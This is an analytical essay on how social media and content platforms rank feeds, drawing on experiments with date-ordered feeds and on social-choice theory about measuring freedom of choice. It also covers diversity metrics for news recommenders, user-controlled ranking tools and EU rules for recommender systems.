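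Asking people what they want may therefore have favoured views they already held. Their answers are hard to dismiss as careless, since they had just considered each tweet. The finding is less certain than those in the table, because Milli and colleagues had not pre-registered this part of the study. Each timeline also drew on only about twenty tweets, and an engagement algorithm had picked half of them. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from their opponents.

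The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and X has released newer versions of its algorithm since 2023. The audit measured reactions to single tweets, which may not last. Later experiments on lasting effects had mixed results. Turning X's own algorithm on or off in the summer of 2023 did not measurably change people's hostility towards the opposing party, but *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that hostility did change when researchers re-ranked X feeds themselves.

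### Newest first

Date order avoids many of these difficulties. It needs no predictions about Ana, and a post doesn't rank higher because it makes her angry. She can understand the rule and check whether the platform follows it. The European Union requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and date order is an obvious way to provide one.

But showing the newest items first rewards people who post often. Suppose Ana follows ten accounts, and one posts 41 times a day while the others post once each. If the posts are spread evenly through the day, about eight of the ten newest will come from the busy account. A friend's only post of the day drops out of the top ten after about five hours, and the friend could stay there longer by posting more. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* makes a similar point about Facebook, where a feed in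 date order would combine the posts from every page and group a person follows without any penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers".

A ranking algorithm can keep frequent posters from dominating a feed, as X's does by lowering the scores of authors who keep reappearing. If a platform applied the same correction to a feed sorted by date, it would have to decide how many posts from one person are too many.

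Sorting by date also requires a pool of items to sort. On social media, this is usually posts from the accounts a person follows, so the feed depends on her earlier choices, perhaps made with an algorithm's help. On a film service, it would be the whole catalogue. Ana would then see whatever the service had added most recently, and she wouldn't see a ten-year-old documentary about her home town unless someone uploaded it again.

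### Experiments with feeds in date order

The largest test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to move a random sample of consenting users to feeds in date order. The study ran from October to December and covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

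People with date-ordered feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Whether date order improved the Facebook feed depends on how much one cares about civility and about reliable sources.

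The feeds also became less partisan by one measure. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1 per cent of what people saw on Facebook in date order, compared with 53.7 per cent under the algorithm, though the share from sources on the other side also fell, from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. The pattern may have been different for political posts. Solomon Messing points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that people saw more political content from like-minded sources in date order than under the algorithm, according to the study's supplementary material.

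Three months of date-ordered feeds produced no significant change in polarisation, knowledge of the election or political participation. Iyer gives some reasons to be cautious about concluding that the choice of algorithm has little effect on people's opinions: the experiment may have been too short, and participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could influence what those friends passed on.

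Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found another reason. In summer 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic feed or to date order for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used date order, so the researchers could observe what happened when people switched in either direction.

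Among people who started with date order, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed with date order. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents. Switching from the algorithm to date order had no comparable effect.

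Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is whom people follow. X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20 per cent more likely to appear and liberal posts about 3 per cent more likely. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who kept their feed in date order. People who had used the algorithm from the start kept following the same kinds of account after the researchers turned it off.

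At the end of the experiment, the researchers also compared what participants would have seen in date order. Among people who had started with date order, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who hadn't. Turning off a platform's algorithm therefore doesn't give users the feed they would have had without it.

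This explanation is plausible but not certain. Gauthier and colleagues assigned the feeds at random, but participants had chosen their original setting. People who had picked date order may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control, and may have reacted differently for that reason. The results also concern one platform in one summer, and an algorithm that promoted both political sides equally might have had other effects.

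### What each default favours

Gauthier and colleagues also compared the first hundred posts that several hundred participants would have seen in date order and in the algorithmic feed. News organisations wrote 26.7 per cent of the posts in date order and 11.3 per cent of those in the algorithmic feed. Political activists' share rose from 21.5 per cent in date order to 27.3 per cent under the algorithm, and entertainment accounts' share rose from 42.4 to 51.6 per cent. The median post had 40 likes in date order and 933 in the algorithmic feed.

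Neither ranking by engagement nor sorting by date is neutral in effect, even when people are only choosing how to spend an evening. Engagement ranking favours activities that get a quick reaction on the platform. This puts a language lesson at a disadvantage because its benefits may take months to appear, and a walk along the river because it produces no clicks. Date order favours recent items and people who post often, which suits breaking news better than a film that took five years to make. It also works best for people who already know whom to follow.

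Date order is easier to justify neutrally than engagement ranking. A platform can defend it as predictable and hard to manipulate without any opinion about how people should live. Engagement ranking can also avoid taking sides between thrillers and language lessons, but its defender has to explain why Ana's clicks should count for more than her regrets. The fact that she chose to click is not enough, since she also chose to set a limit on her phone.

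## Can sets of options be compared by number and variety alone?

A platform might give Ana as much choice as possible and let her decide what is worth her evening, rather than judging that itself. It would then need a way to tell which of two sets of options offers more freedom of choice. If number and variety were enough, the platform could compare the sets without judging the options in them.

When economists compare sets of options, they usually compare everything one person can choose with everything another can. For Ana's feed, the relevant sets are the groups of three items that could appear on her screen, because all six items may remain available through search whichever three are shown.

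### Counting options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three axioms. They wrote A ≿ B when set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B when A offers more, and A ∼ B when they offer the same amount.

1. All sets with one option tie, because none of them offers a choice: {x} ∼ {y}.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
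3. Adding the same new option to two sets preserves their order: A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}, where z is in neither set.

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, which means that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They proved that anyone who accepts all of these assumptions must rank sets by counting their options, so that A ≿ B if and only if A contains at least as many options as B.

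The proof works by swapping one option at a time. By the first axiom, {thriller 1} ∼ {documentary}. Adding thrillers 2 and 3 to both sides preserves the tie, so the three thrillers offer as much freedom as the documentary with those two thrillers. The same step replaces thriller 2 with the language lesson, and then thriller 3 with the poker table. By transitivity, the three thrillers tie with the documentary, the lesson and the poker table. Any two sets of equal size tie for the same reason.

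Larger sets rank higher because the same options can be added to both sides of the second axiom, {x, y} ≻ {x}. A set therefore always ranks above the set left when one of its options is removed. Since all sets of equal size tie, it also ranks above every other set of that smaller size.

All twenty of the three-item slates that Ana could see therefore tie, and any four items rank above any three. Counting gives a curator a reason to make her slate longer, but no reason to choose one slate of three over another. Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive" principle. Their theorem shows that it follows from their axioms, so a critic of counting has to say which axiom is wrong.

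### Three bad options and three good ones

Amartya Sen objected that three options a person thinks are bad give her less freedom than three she thinks are good. In his example, he can get home from the office only by hopping on one leg in one case, and only by walking normally in the other. Each case offers one option, so the two tie under the first axiom, but Sen thought it absurd to say that his effective freedom was the same in both.

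Sen therefore objects mainly to the first axiom. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows that keeping it rules out rankings that distinguish good options from bad ones, even when he weakens the other two axioms. In his version, adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, and removing a shared option from two sets need not preserve their order. The only rankings left count options up to some cap and ignore the rest. With a cap of two, for instance, any two options offer as much freedom as any two hundred.

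The second axiom also has problems. In *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, Potoms and Lauwers (2012) discuss another of Sen's examples, in which someone with twelve equally good options gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. If freedom is measured by counting options, this person now has more freedom. Potoms and Lauwers quote Pattanaik and Xu, who later conceded that even people who value freedom for its own sake would not normally agree.

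The third axiom gives implausible results when options resemble each other. If the documentary alone offers as much freedom as thriller 1 alone, the axiom implies that the two sets remain tied when thriller 2 is added to each. A documentary and a thriller would then offer no more freedom than two near-identical thrillers. Someone who cares about variety will reject that conclusion even if all the items are good.

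One way to account for quality is to drop the first axiom and give each option a weight. Foster raises the possibility of adding up the weights instead of counting the options, which would let three good options rank above three bad ones. But someone would have to set the weights for the documentary and the poker table, much as engineers set the weights in a value model.

### Counting kinds of option

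A curator who wants variety could instead count kinds of option, so that three near-identical thrillers count as one. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) describes a rule for doing this that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. The rule takes as given which pairs of options are similar. It sorts each set into the fewest possible groups in which all the options are similar to each other, then counts the groups.

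The result of the comparison depends on how the curator decides which items are similar. One curator might sort Ana's items by format, into films, lessons and games. Another might sort them by purpose, into excitement (the thrillers), learning (the documentary and the lesson) and gambling (poker).

| Slate | Options | Groups by format | Groups by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three thrillers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
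| Thriller, documentary, poker | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Documentary, lesson, poker | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both curators prefer either of the mixed slates to three thrillers, but they disagree about which mixed slate offers more variety.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that a curator can't avoid the disagreement by taking every possible feature into account. Suppose the curator counts every possible class of Ana's six items, with no view about which classes matter. Each item is either in a class or outside it, so there are 2⁶ = 64 classes. Any two items appear together in 2⁴ = 16 of them, because each of the other four can be in or out. By this measure, two thrillers are no more alike than a thriller and the poker table. The two thrillers share the class of all thrillers, but the thriller and the poker table share the class that contains only those two, and it counts just as much.

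Watanabe's result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, because by the same reasoning a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The thrillers count as more alike only if someone gives some features more weight than others. The psychologist Douglas Medin and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that if stripes are given enough weight, a zebra resembles a barber's pole more than it resembles a horse.

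The theorem rules out a measure of similarity that makes no assumptions about which features matter, but it doesn't show that those assumptions must be about the good life. A platform can treat two uploads of the same film as one option because the files match. It can also test whether people who want one thriller will accept another instead, which is a question of fact. Human ideas of similarity also have practical uses, such as recognising a tiger after having seen one before.

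The curator may still rely on a theory of the good to explain why one kind of similarity should decide what Ana sees. For example, a curator who sorts by purpose, believing that a good evening should offer both excitement and learning, has an opinion about what would make Ana's evening good. If the curator sorts by format only because the database already has those labels, the choice is arbitrary and need not reflect any such opinion.

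### Counting what a reasonable person might choose

Variety alone doesn't meet Sen's objection, since three terrible options of different kinds still make three groups. In *On Preference and Freedom*, Pattanaik and Xu (1998) therefore consider the preferences a reasonable person could have. Under one of their rules, an option counts only if a reasonable person could rank it first, or tied for first, in the set, so being beheaded at dawn would not count.

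Suppose no reasonable person would put the poker table first, but reasonable people could favour the documentary or the lesson. The slate with all three then counts as two options. The three thrillers still count as three, because someone could easily like them equally. This rule excludes the bad option but ranks three near-identical thrillers above a much more varied slate. The curator could avoid that by counting only the groups that contain something a reasonable person might choose. The mixed slate would then win by two to one if the documentary and the lesson count as different kinds, but the slates would tie if the two are grouped together because both are for learning.

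The comparison now depends on whose preferences count as reasonable. Puppe and Xu mention several readings in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. The relevant preferences could be the different points of view within one person, the preferences of everyone in her society, or all those that a reasonable person could conceivably have. Using everyone's actual preferences spares the curator from judging them, but some people prefer poker, so the poker table would count again. Foster observes that if every logically possible preference is allowed, his version of this approach reduces to counting options. If only one person's preferences are allowed, a set is as good as its best option, and the number of options doesn't matter.

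To exclude the poker table, a curator has to claim that no reasonable person would want it most. A thin theory of the good might be enough to support that claim if Ana could lose her savings. But if she can lose only five dollars, it is hard to call her unreasonable for choosing poker without judging whether gambling is a worthwhile way to spend an evening.

Even with an agreed list of reasonable preferences, these rules can conflict. The economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden showed in 1982 that the first axiom is inconsistent with the idea that only attractive additions matter. Suppose every reasonable person would prefer the documentary to a silent copy of it. Having both then offers more freedom than having only the silent copy, because the original is an attractive addition, but no more than having only the original, because the silent copy is not. This contradicts the first axiom,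 under which either version alone offers the same freedom. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* describes a related problem in which five conditions each seem plausible but cannot all hold.

Puppe and Xu found another difficulty when they examined a rule that pools two sets and counts how many of the options that matter in the pool come from each. For example, a curator might compare three sets. The first has three ordinary thrillers, the second has one acclaimed thriller that every reasonable person would prefer to those three, and the third has a documentary and a lesson. The ordinary thrillers beat the documentary and the lesson by three to two, and the documentary and the lesson beat the acclaimed thriller by two to one. But the acclaimed thriller beats the ordinary thrillers by one to zero, because they don't matter when it is in the pool. The ranking is circular,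 so the curator could not use it to find a best set.

Some comparisons of sets may not need a theory of the good. If one set contains everything in another plus something attractive, people with very different values could agree that it offers more choice. The difficulty arises when each set has something the other lacks, as is usual when a screen has room for only three options.

### Do people value choice for its own sake?

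A defender of counting could reply that economists are overcomplicating a simple idea, and that most people associate freedom with the number of options. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues tested the second claim in *Freedom Counts* (2023), with 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two men who needed a minor operation and whose insurance plans covered different hospitals. All the hospitals provided the same quality of medical care, but they had separate ratings out of 100 for their other staff and for comfort.

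Participants compared fifteen pairs of plans. For each pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was better overall. The table gives the percentages for three of the pairs, leaving out people who called the plans equal. The numbers in brackets are the ratings for staff and comfort.

| Plan A | Plan B | A has more freedom | B has more freedom | A is better overall | B is better overall |
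|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital (80, 80) | One hospital (60, 60) | 42.2 | 2.7 | 86.9 | 2.5 |
| Two hospitals (70, 90 and 71, 89) | The same two and a third (20, 30) | 14.9 | 55.2 | 27.6 | 24.6 |
| Three hospitals (70, 70; 50, 71; 72, 65) | One hospital (81, 92) | 68.5 | 24.0 | 15.9 | 72.5 |

In the first comparison, 55 per cent said the two men had the same freedom, as the first axiom implies, but 42 per cent agreed with Sen. In the second, most people thought adding a very bad third hospital increased freedom, but only a quarter thought it made the plan better. Ferreira and colleagues matched each participant to the rule that best fitted all fifteen answers. When judging freedom, 68 per cent of participants fitted rules based mainly on the number of options. When judging the overall quality of a plan, only 16 per cent did, and the fit was less close.

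Ferreira and colleagues also looked for people who value choice for itself. They counted an answer as evidence of this if a participant thought one plan was better overall and offered more freedom, but that its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. Participants gave such an answer 48 per cent of the time when it was possible, and 85 per cent of them did so at least once. The average participant had about seven opportunities, so a single such answer could be a slip, but 58 per cent gave three or more. The rate was lower, at 27 per cent, when the plan with more freedom had a worse best hospital.

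Most people therefore seem to value some choice for its own sake, though usually not enough to accept a worse outcome. The survey asked about other people's imaginary plans, and participants had to think about freedom just before giving their overall view, which may have made freedom seem more important. The largest sets had only three hospitals, so the results don't show that people want ever longer lists. A curator could still cite the survey as a reason to offer Ana several options, and would only have to claim that people want choice, not that it is good for her. The findings would help much less with deciding which options to offer.

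### Diversity in news recommendations

Many news organisations face this problem in practice because they want recommenders that show people a diverse selection. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations (2025)* distinguishes between descriptive measures of diversity, which assess how much the items on a list differ, and normative measures, which assess whether the list serves some social goal, such as including more voices in public debate.

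The best-known normative measures come from *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020). They build on work by a co-author, the legal scholar Natali Helberger, on what the media should do under different theories of democracy. Under a liberal theory, people should be left to follow their own interests, even if they mostly choose light entertainment. Under a participatory theory, citizens should be informed enough to take part in politics. Under a deliberative theory, they should also weigh opposing arguments calmly, and under a critical theory, they should hear from marginalised groups, even in an angry or emotional tone.

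Vrijenhoek and colleagues propose five metrics and explain what each theory would want from them. A dash means that they set no particular target.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: distance from the reader's past reading | Low | Higher for topics, low for complexity | – | – |
| Fragmentation: difference between the stories readers get | High | Low | Low | Low |
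| Activation: strength of emotion | – | Moderate | Low | High |
| Representation: desired mix of opinions | – | As in society | Equal | Reversed |
| Alternative Voices: presence of minorities | – | Fairly high | – | High |

A recommender that gives every reader different stories does well on fragmentation by the liberal theory and badly by the other three. Representation is even more revealing, because the formula itself needs a target:

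Representation = Σ p(o) × log( p(o) / q(o) )

The sum runs over all opinions o, where p(o) is the share of attention an opinion should get and q(o) is its share of what the reader was recommended, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. A score of zero means the recommendations match the target exactly, and higher scores mean a worse match. In the participatory version, p(o) is the opinion's share of all available articles, which stands in for its share in society. The deliberative version gives every opinion the same share, and the critical version reverses the shares so that the rarest opinion gets the most attention.

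Suppose 80 per cent of the available articles about a planned road support it and 20 per cent oppose it. With natural logarithms, three possible lists of ten articles would score as follows:

| Articles for and against | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0 |

Each list is perfect according to one theory. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't regard any theory as better than the others and think media companies should choose one that suits their mission.

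The formula also treats every opinion as a separate category, even when two are similar. If an analyst divides the road's opponents into those who object to its cost and those who object to its noise, equal representation gives opponents two-thirds of the articles instead of half. Ana's three thrillers had the same effect on a simple count. In both cases, someone has to decide what counts as one option.

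A theory of democracy need not be a theory of the good life. An editor could want citizens to hear both sides about the road because they will vote on it, without thinking that people who follow politics live better than people who watch cat videos. The participatory theory is harder to separate from a theory of the good life, since under it citizens should put the common good before their own development. Either way, the metrics depend on a political ideal that cannot be derived from the number and variety of options.

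Recent work largely accepts this. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems (2025)* concludes that there is arguably no single right approach, because the right kind of diversity depends on the kind of democracy the recommender is meant to support. Researchers have also made the metrics more sensitive to the order of a list, but they still apply them differently. *D-RDW (2025)* measures representation by which political parties appear in the articles, while *Democratizing News Recommenders (2025)* uses frames, the angles from which articles present a subject. A list that quotes every party but treats immigration only as a matter of crime could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

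*Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) compared two targets for the mix of categories in news recommendations, using data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. One target was the mix among the articles that editors had selected as candidates, and the other was an equal share for every category. Adjusting the recommendations towards the editors' mix made them slightly better at predicting clicks, while adjusting them towards equal shares generally made them worse.

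The equal target also reduced variety in the articles recommended across all readers. With an older adjustment method that Kruse and colleagues tested alongside their own, each reader's top ten came very close to equal shares. But of the 155 candidate articles, the number that appeared in at least one reader's top ten fell from 137 (88.4 per cent) to 120 (77.4 per cent). This is probably because small categories contain few articles, so the same ones had to appear repeatedly. Whether the recommendations became more diverse therefore depends on whether one counts categories or articles.

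## Do user controls hand the judgment to the user?

If a platform can't decide which slate to show Ana based on number and variety, it could let her set the criteria. She would say what she wants more or less of, and the software would follow her instructions, so the platform would not need to decide what is worth her evening. She could also ask for what she wishes she wanted, which may not show in her clicks.

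But instructions still leave some choices to the platform. Suppose Ana's slate has two thrillers and the documentary, and she writes "fewer thrillers, more about my home town". The platform could drop one thriller or both, for tonight or for good. The pool has no other item about her home town, so the platform has to fill the gap with something else, and nothing she wrote favours the language lesson over the poker table. How much of the judgment passes to her depends on how strictly the platform must follow her instructions and how much they leave it to decide.

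### What platforms offered by late 2026

Users have long been able to follow an account, hide a post or press "Not interested". In 2026 the large platforms added controls that work on whole topics or accept written requests. Meta's version, Your Algorithm, shows people the topics its system has inferred they like and lets them edit the list. It launched for Instagram's short videos in December 2025, then expanded to Instagram's main feed and Explore page in June 2026 and to Facebook that October (Сизов, 2026, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*). Facebook users can add or remove interests by typing them into a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

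Threads, Meta's platform for short posts, lets people make requests to the algorithm in a public post. In June 2026 it added "Your Algo", which WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate* describes as a private way to make such requests. TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters.

Someone has to decide what counts as a topic. An Instagram employee explains in an essay carried by the Civic Tech Field Guide that ranking systems represent posts as numbers, with similar posts close together as if on a map. Language models can now give a cluster of posts a name, such as "men's fashion", which users can then edit. TikTok's "Creative arts" topic covers painting, drawing, graphic design and art tutorials, according to AIChief's *social medias new era user commanded algorithms*. A user who loves painting and is bored by graphic design can't express that with this setting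 alone.

### How much a request counts

Meta's *User Control* (2026) says the company wants people to be "in charge of the types of content you'd like to see". Its *Facebook Reels AI system* promises less, saying that hiding a video "helps the system show you fewer similar reels". Meta also combines users' new written requests with what it already infers from their viewing and other behaviour. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, notes that Meta has not published a formula for how much the requests count.

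X's public code does contain such a number. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's reading of the code in late 2026, X multiplies the predicted chance of a "not interested" by −55.72 and the predicted chance of a like by 0.708. The penalty for a "not interested" is therefore almost 79 times the size of the credit for a like. Users did not set this penalty. X had raised it in steps from −43.2 in August, and users who pressed the button then could not have known how much it would count by the winter.

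Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, is concerned that a user's request may not have a lasting effect. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend's results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. If the reader asks it to stop and the platform treats the request as just another signal, later behaviour can outweigh it. Instagram's full reset doesn't solve this, because the feed immediately starts learning from behaviour again.

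Trattner wants a pause to last as long as the platform said it would, even if the reader opens one related article. Trattner also wants platforms to let people suspend a single inferred interest without losing the rest, and to tell them what will replace it. A softer "show less" would still be allowed to adapt over time. That exception seems sensible, since people change their minds and often word requests too broadly. For example, someone who blocks politics during a bad week may still want to know that her polling station has moved.

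A platform can also treat a user's action as a request when the user didn't mean it as one. Since December 2025, Meta (2025) has used people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. If Ana asked Meta's assistant about poker odds to settle an argument between friends, the question could influence her feed.

### Ranking X by 78 values

Researchers have built tools that give users more control than the platforms do. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by values such as "Wisdom", "Equality" or "Adding humor". The user selects values and gives each one a weight between −1 and 1. The extension collects about 70 posts from the feed, and a language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly it expresses each selected value. A post's score is the sum of these ratings, each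 multiplied by the weight for that value.

Suppose Ana gives "Knowledge" a weight of 1 and "Cheerful" a weight of 0.6. A news report that the model rates 2 for knowledge and 0 for cheerfulness scores 2, and a joke rated 0 for knowledge and 2 for cheerfulness scores 1.2. If the model had rated the report as only weakly informative, giving it a 1 for knowledge, the report would have scored 1 and the joke would have ranked first, even though Ana's weights were the same.

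Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed twelve people who tried the extension with a single list of values and then with the full library. Ten of them preferred the library. In an experiment with 257 people, 44 received all 78 values and each of the others received one of the six published lists from which the library was drawn. Those with the library used about half of its values on average, and 32 per cent used even the least popular one. People with a single list named 84 values they wanted but didn't have. The library had a match for 55 of these, but none for people who wanted to see more about accumulating wealth or queerness.

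The researchers made many decisions in building the library itself. The six lists contained 145 values, and they kept only the 111 that a model could detect in a single post. This removed "Diversity of Content", which describes a whole feed, and "Control over your recommender", which the extension was meant to provide. They then merged values whose ratings tended to rise and fall together in a sample of posts, keeping the first of each pair, and ended with 78. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that two values can appear in the same posts and still matter separately to a reader, but a longer list would have been harder to use.

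The language model's ratings also involve judgment. In a test on twelve of the values, the model agreed with the average of five human raters about whether a value was present 81 per cent of the time, with agreement on single values ranging from 69 to 100 per cent. It was closer to the average than individual raters usually were, so replacing it with a person would probably not help. But Ana's idea of wisdom may differ from the average, and although she can change how much weight wisdom gets, she can't change how it is defined.

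The list of values on offer also seems to have affected what people asked for. Participants who had "Equality" on a short list gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group found more precise values, such as "Tolerance". Another possible explanation is that people with 78 values and ten minutes to adjust them gave each one little attention. The most used value, "Knowledge, Informativeness", was one of five that the extension showed on its opening screen.

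### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

A user who can't tell whether the software followed her instructions has little control over it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested this. It replaced the library with 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory also describes which values conflict, such as caring for others and personal achievement.

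In the first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed side by side. X's algorithm had ordered one, and the other started with posts expressing a value the person held strongly. Participants correctly picked the feed for that value 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to pick out the resulting feed.

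| What participants did | Correct choices | Share recognised, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a feed ranked by one value they held | 76.1% | 52% |
| Changed one slider | 72.6% | 45% |
| Changed several sliders | 61.5% | 23% |

The last column follows from assuming that people truly recognise a share *r* of the feeds and guess the rest, so that they are right in *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 of cases. On that assumption, people who used several sliders could recognise their own feed less than a quarter of the time. Finer control therefore made the result harder to check. The sliders may still have worked as intended, since a feed that balances many values may have no obvious character, and the extension could only reorder posts that X had already supplied.

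Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in the two feeds for the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.06, and they conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That figure alone doesn't support the conclusion, because shuffling the posts at random would also give an average of about zero. The experiments also didn't establish that people would rather read the feeds they had designed.

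Even these researchers hesitate to give users full control. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might limit how far anyone can turn a value up or down compared with other users, so that nobody filters out opposing values completely. Kolluri and colleagues want platforms to nudge people towards diverse content. Whoever sets the limit is again judging what users ought to see, though the researchers may be right that a feed with no dissent is bad for public debate.

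### Feeds built from written intentions

A text box seems to avoid the problem of the menu, because Ana can ask for anything she can put into words. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of this kind, built for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. A user describes the feed she wants, and a language model suggests sources and turns the description into rules about what to include or limit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against those rules, and the user chooses how to balance relevance, recency and popularity. She can edit the sources and rules at any time.

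Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. In a separate check, annotators judged 70 per cent of posts relevant to the user's instructions and said that 7 per cent should have been excluded. Some participants enjoyed being able to like a post without worrying that they would be shown more like it. One was pleased to see researchers' work without their political opinions, which they had failed to filter out by muting thirty keywords.

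Others found that they couldn't say what they wanted. One struggled to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. Unlike clicking, making a request in words depends on people knowing their preferences and being comfortable stating them.

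Bonsai also comes with decisions that its users did not make. The planning model draws its suggestions partly from a database of 1,277 feeds, 300 lists and 205 sets of recommended accounts, which the researchers had collected and filtered. There are four presets for the balance between relevance, recency and popularity, and popularity has its own formula:

Popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

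A post with 30 likes therefore counts as just as popular as one with 10 reposts. Someone who picks the "Trending" preset has asked for popular posts, but the researchers decided what counts as popular, as engineers do when they set the weights in a value model.

A text box can also leave users unaware of what a system can't do. One participant asked Bonsai for posts by people in their area, and it suggested content even though it had no data on where users were. A menu without a "local" button would at least have shown users that this option wasn't available.

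### People who never open the settings

Building a good feed took work. Four of the fifteen participants put in considerable effort and thought it worthwhile, and five made small changes and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either gave up on them or built new ones. All but one of the participants were academics, and five already used custom feeds, so the general public would probably be less patient. El Malki told Schwarz that not all users are ready to make the effort (*What happens when social media users take back control?*, 2026).

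There are few public figures on how many people use the platforms' own controls. About three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' X experiment had been using the default feed, which may be the best indication available. Some of them may have compared it with date order and preferred it. But switching feeds is much easier than writing a list of interests, so people who write one without prompting are probably no more common than people who switch feeds.

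The platform still decides for everyone who leaves the settings alone, which is why Trattner insists that better controls can't replace safe defaults. El Malki and colleagues fear "user agency theatre", in which a company points to seldom-used controls to defend a feed that still maximises engagement. The company's staff may have little reason to build a different kind of feed, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that platforms often tie employees' performance measures and incentives closely to engagement.

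### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users reach the choice directly and change it at any time. Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

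The platforms keep most of the judgment. The articles don't require them to offer topic controls or to let a written request override past behaviour and, as Trattner points out, don't create a general right to a full reset. Platforms can also choose the rule for ranking the feed without profiling, such as date, popularity or an editor's choice. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* criticises most of the very large platforms for making this feed hard to reach or "non-sticky", meaning that the choice doesn't last. It calls on the Commission to enforce Article 27 and eventually to read it as supporting a choice of recommenders from other companies.

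The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further for children, recommending permanent resets and feedback controls with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether platforms protect minors as the Act requires. The Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address unfair personalisation among other things, might bring stronger rules for adults, but it was still in preparation in November 2026.

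### Choosing from a menu of controls

Someone has to select the controls that users are offered. If Ana could choose among several libraries of values instead of using only Alexandria's 78, somebody would still have to decide which libraries to list. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of values" to which any user or community could contribute. With thousands of contributions, it would need a way to search and rank them, so Ana would again be choosing from options a system had selected for her.

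Her control can be real despite this regress. People can use their own judgment to choose among political parties they did not found and dishes they did not invent. If a choice were someone's own only when they had also chosen the options, and the options for choosing those options, nobody would ever have made a choice of their own.

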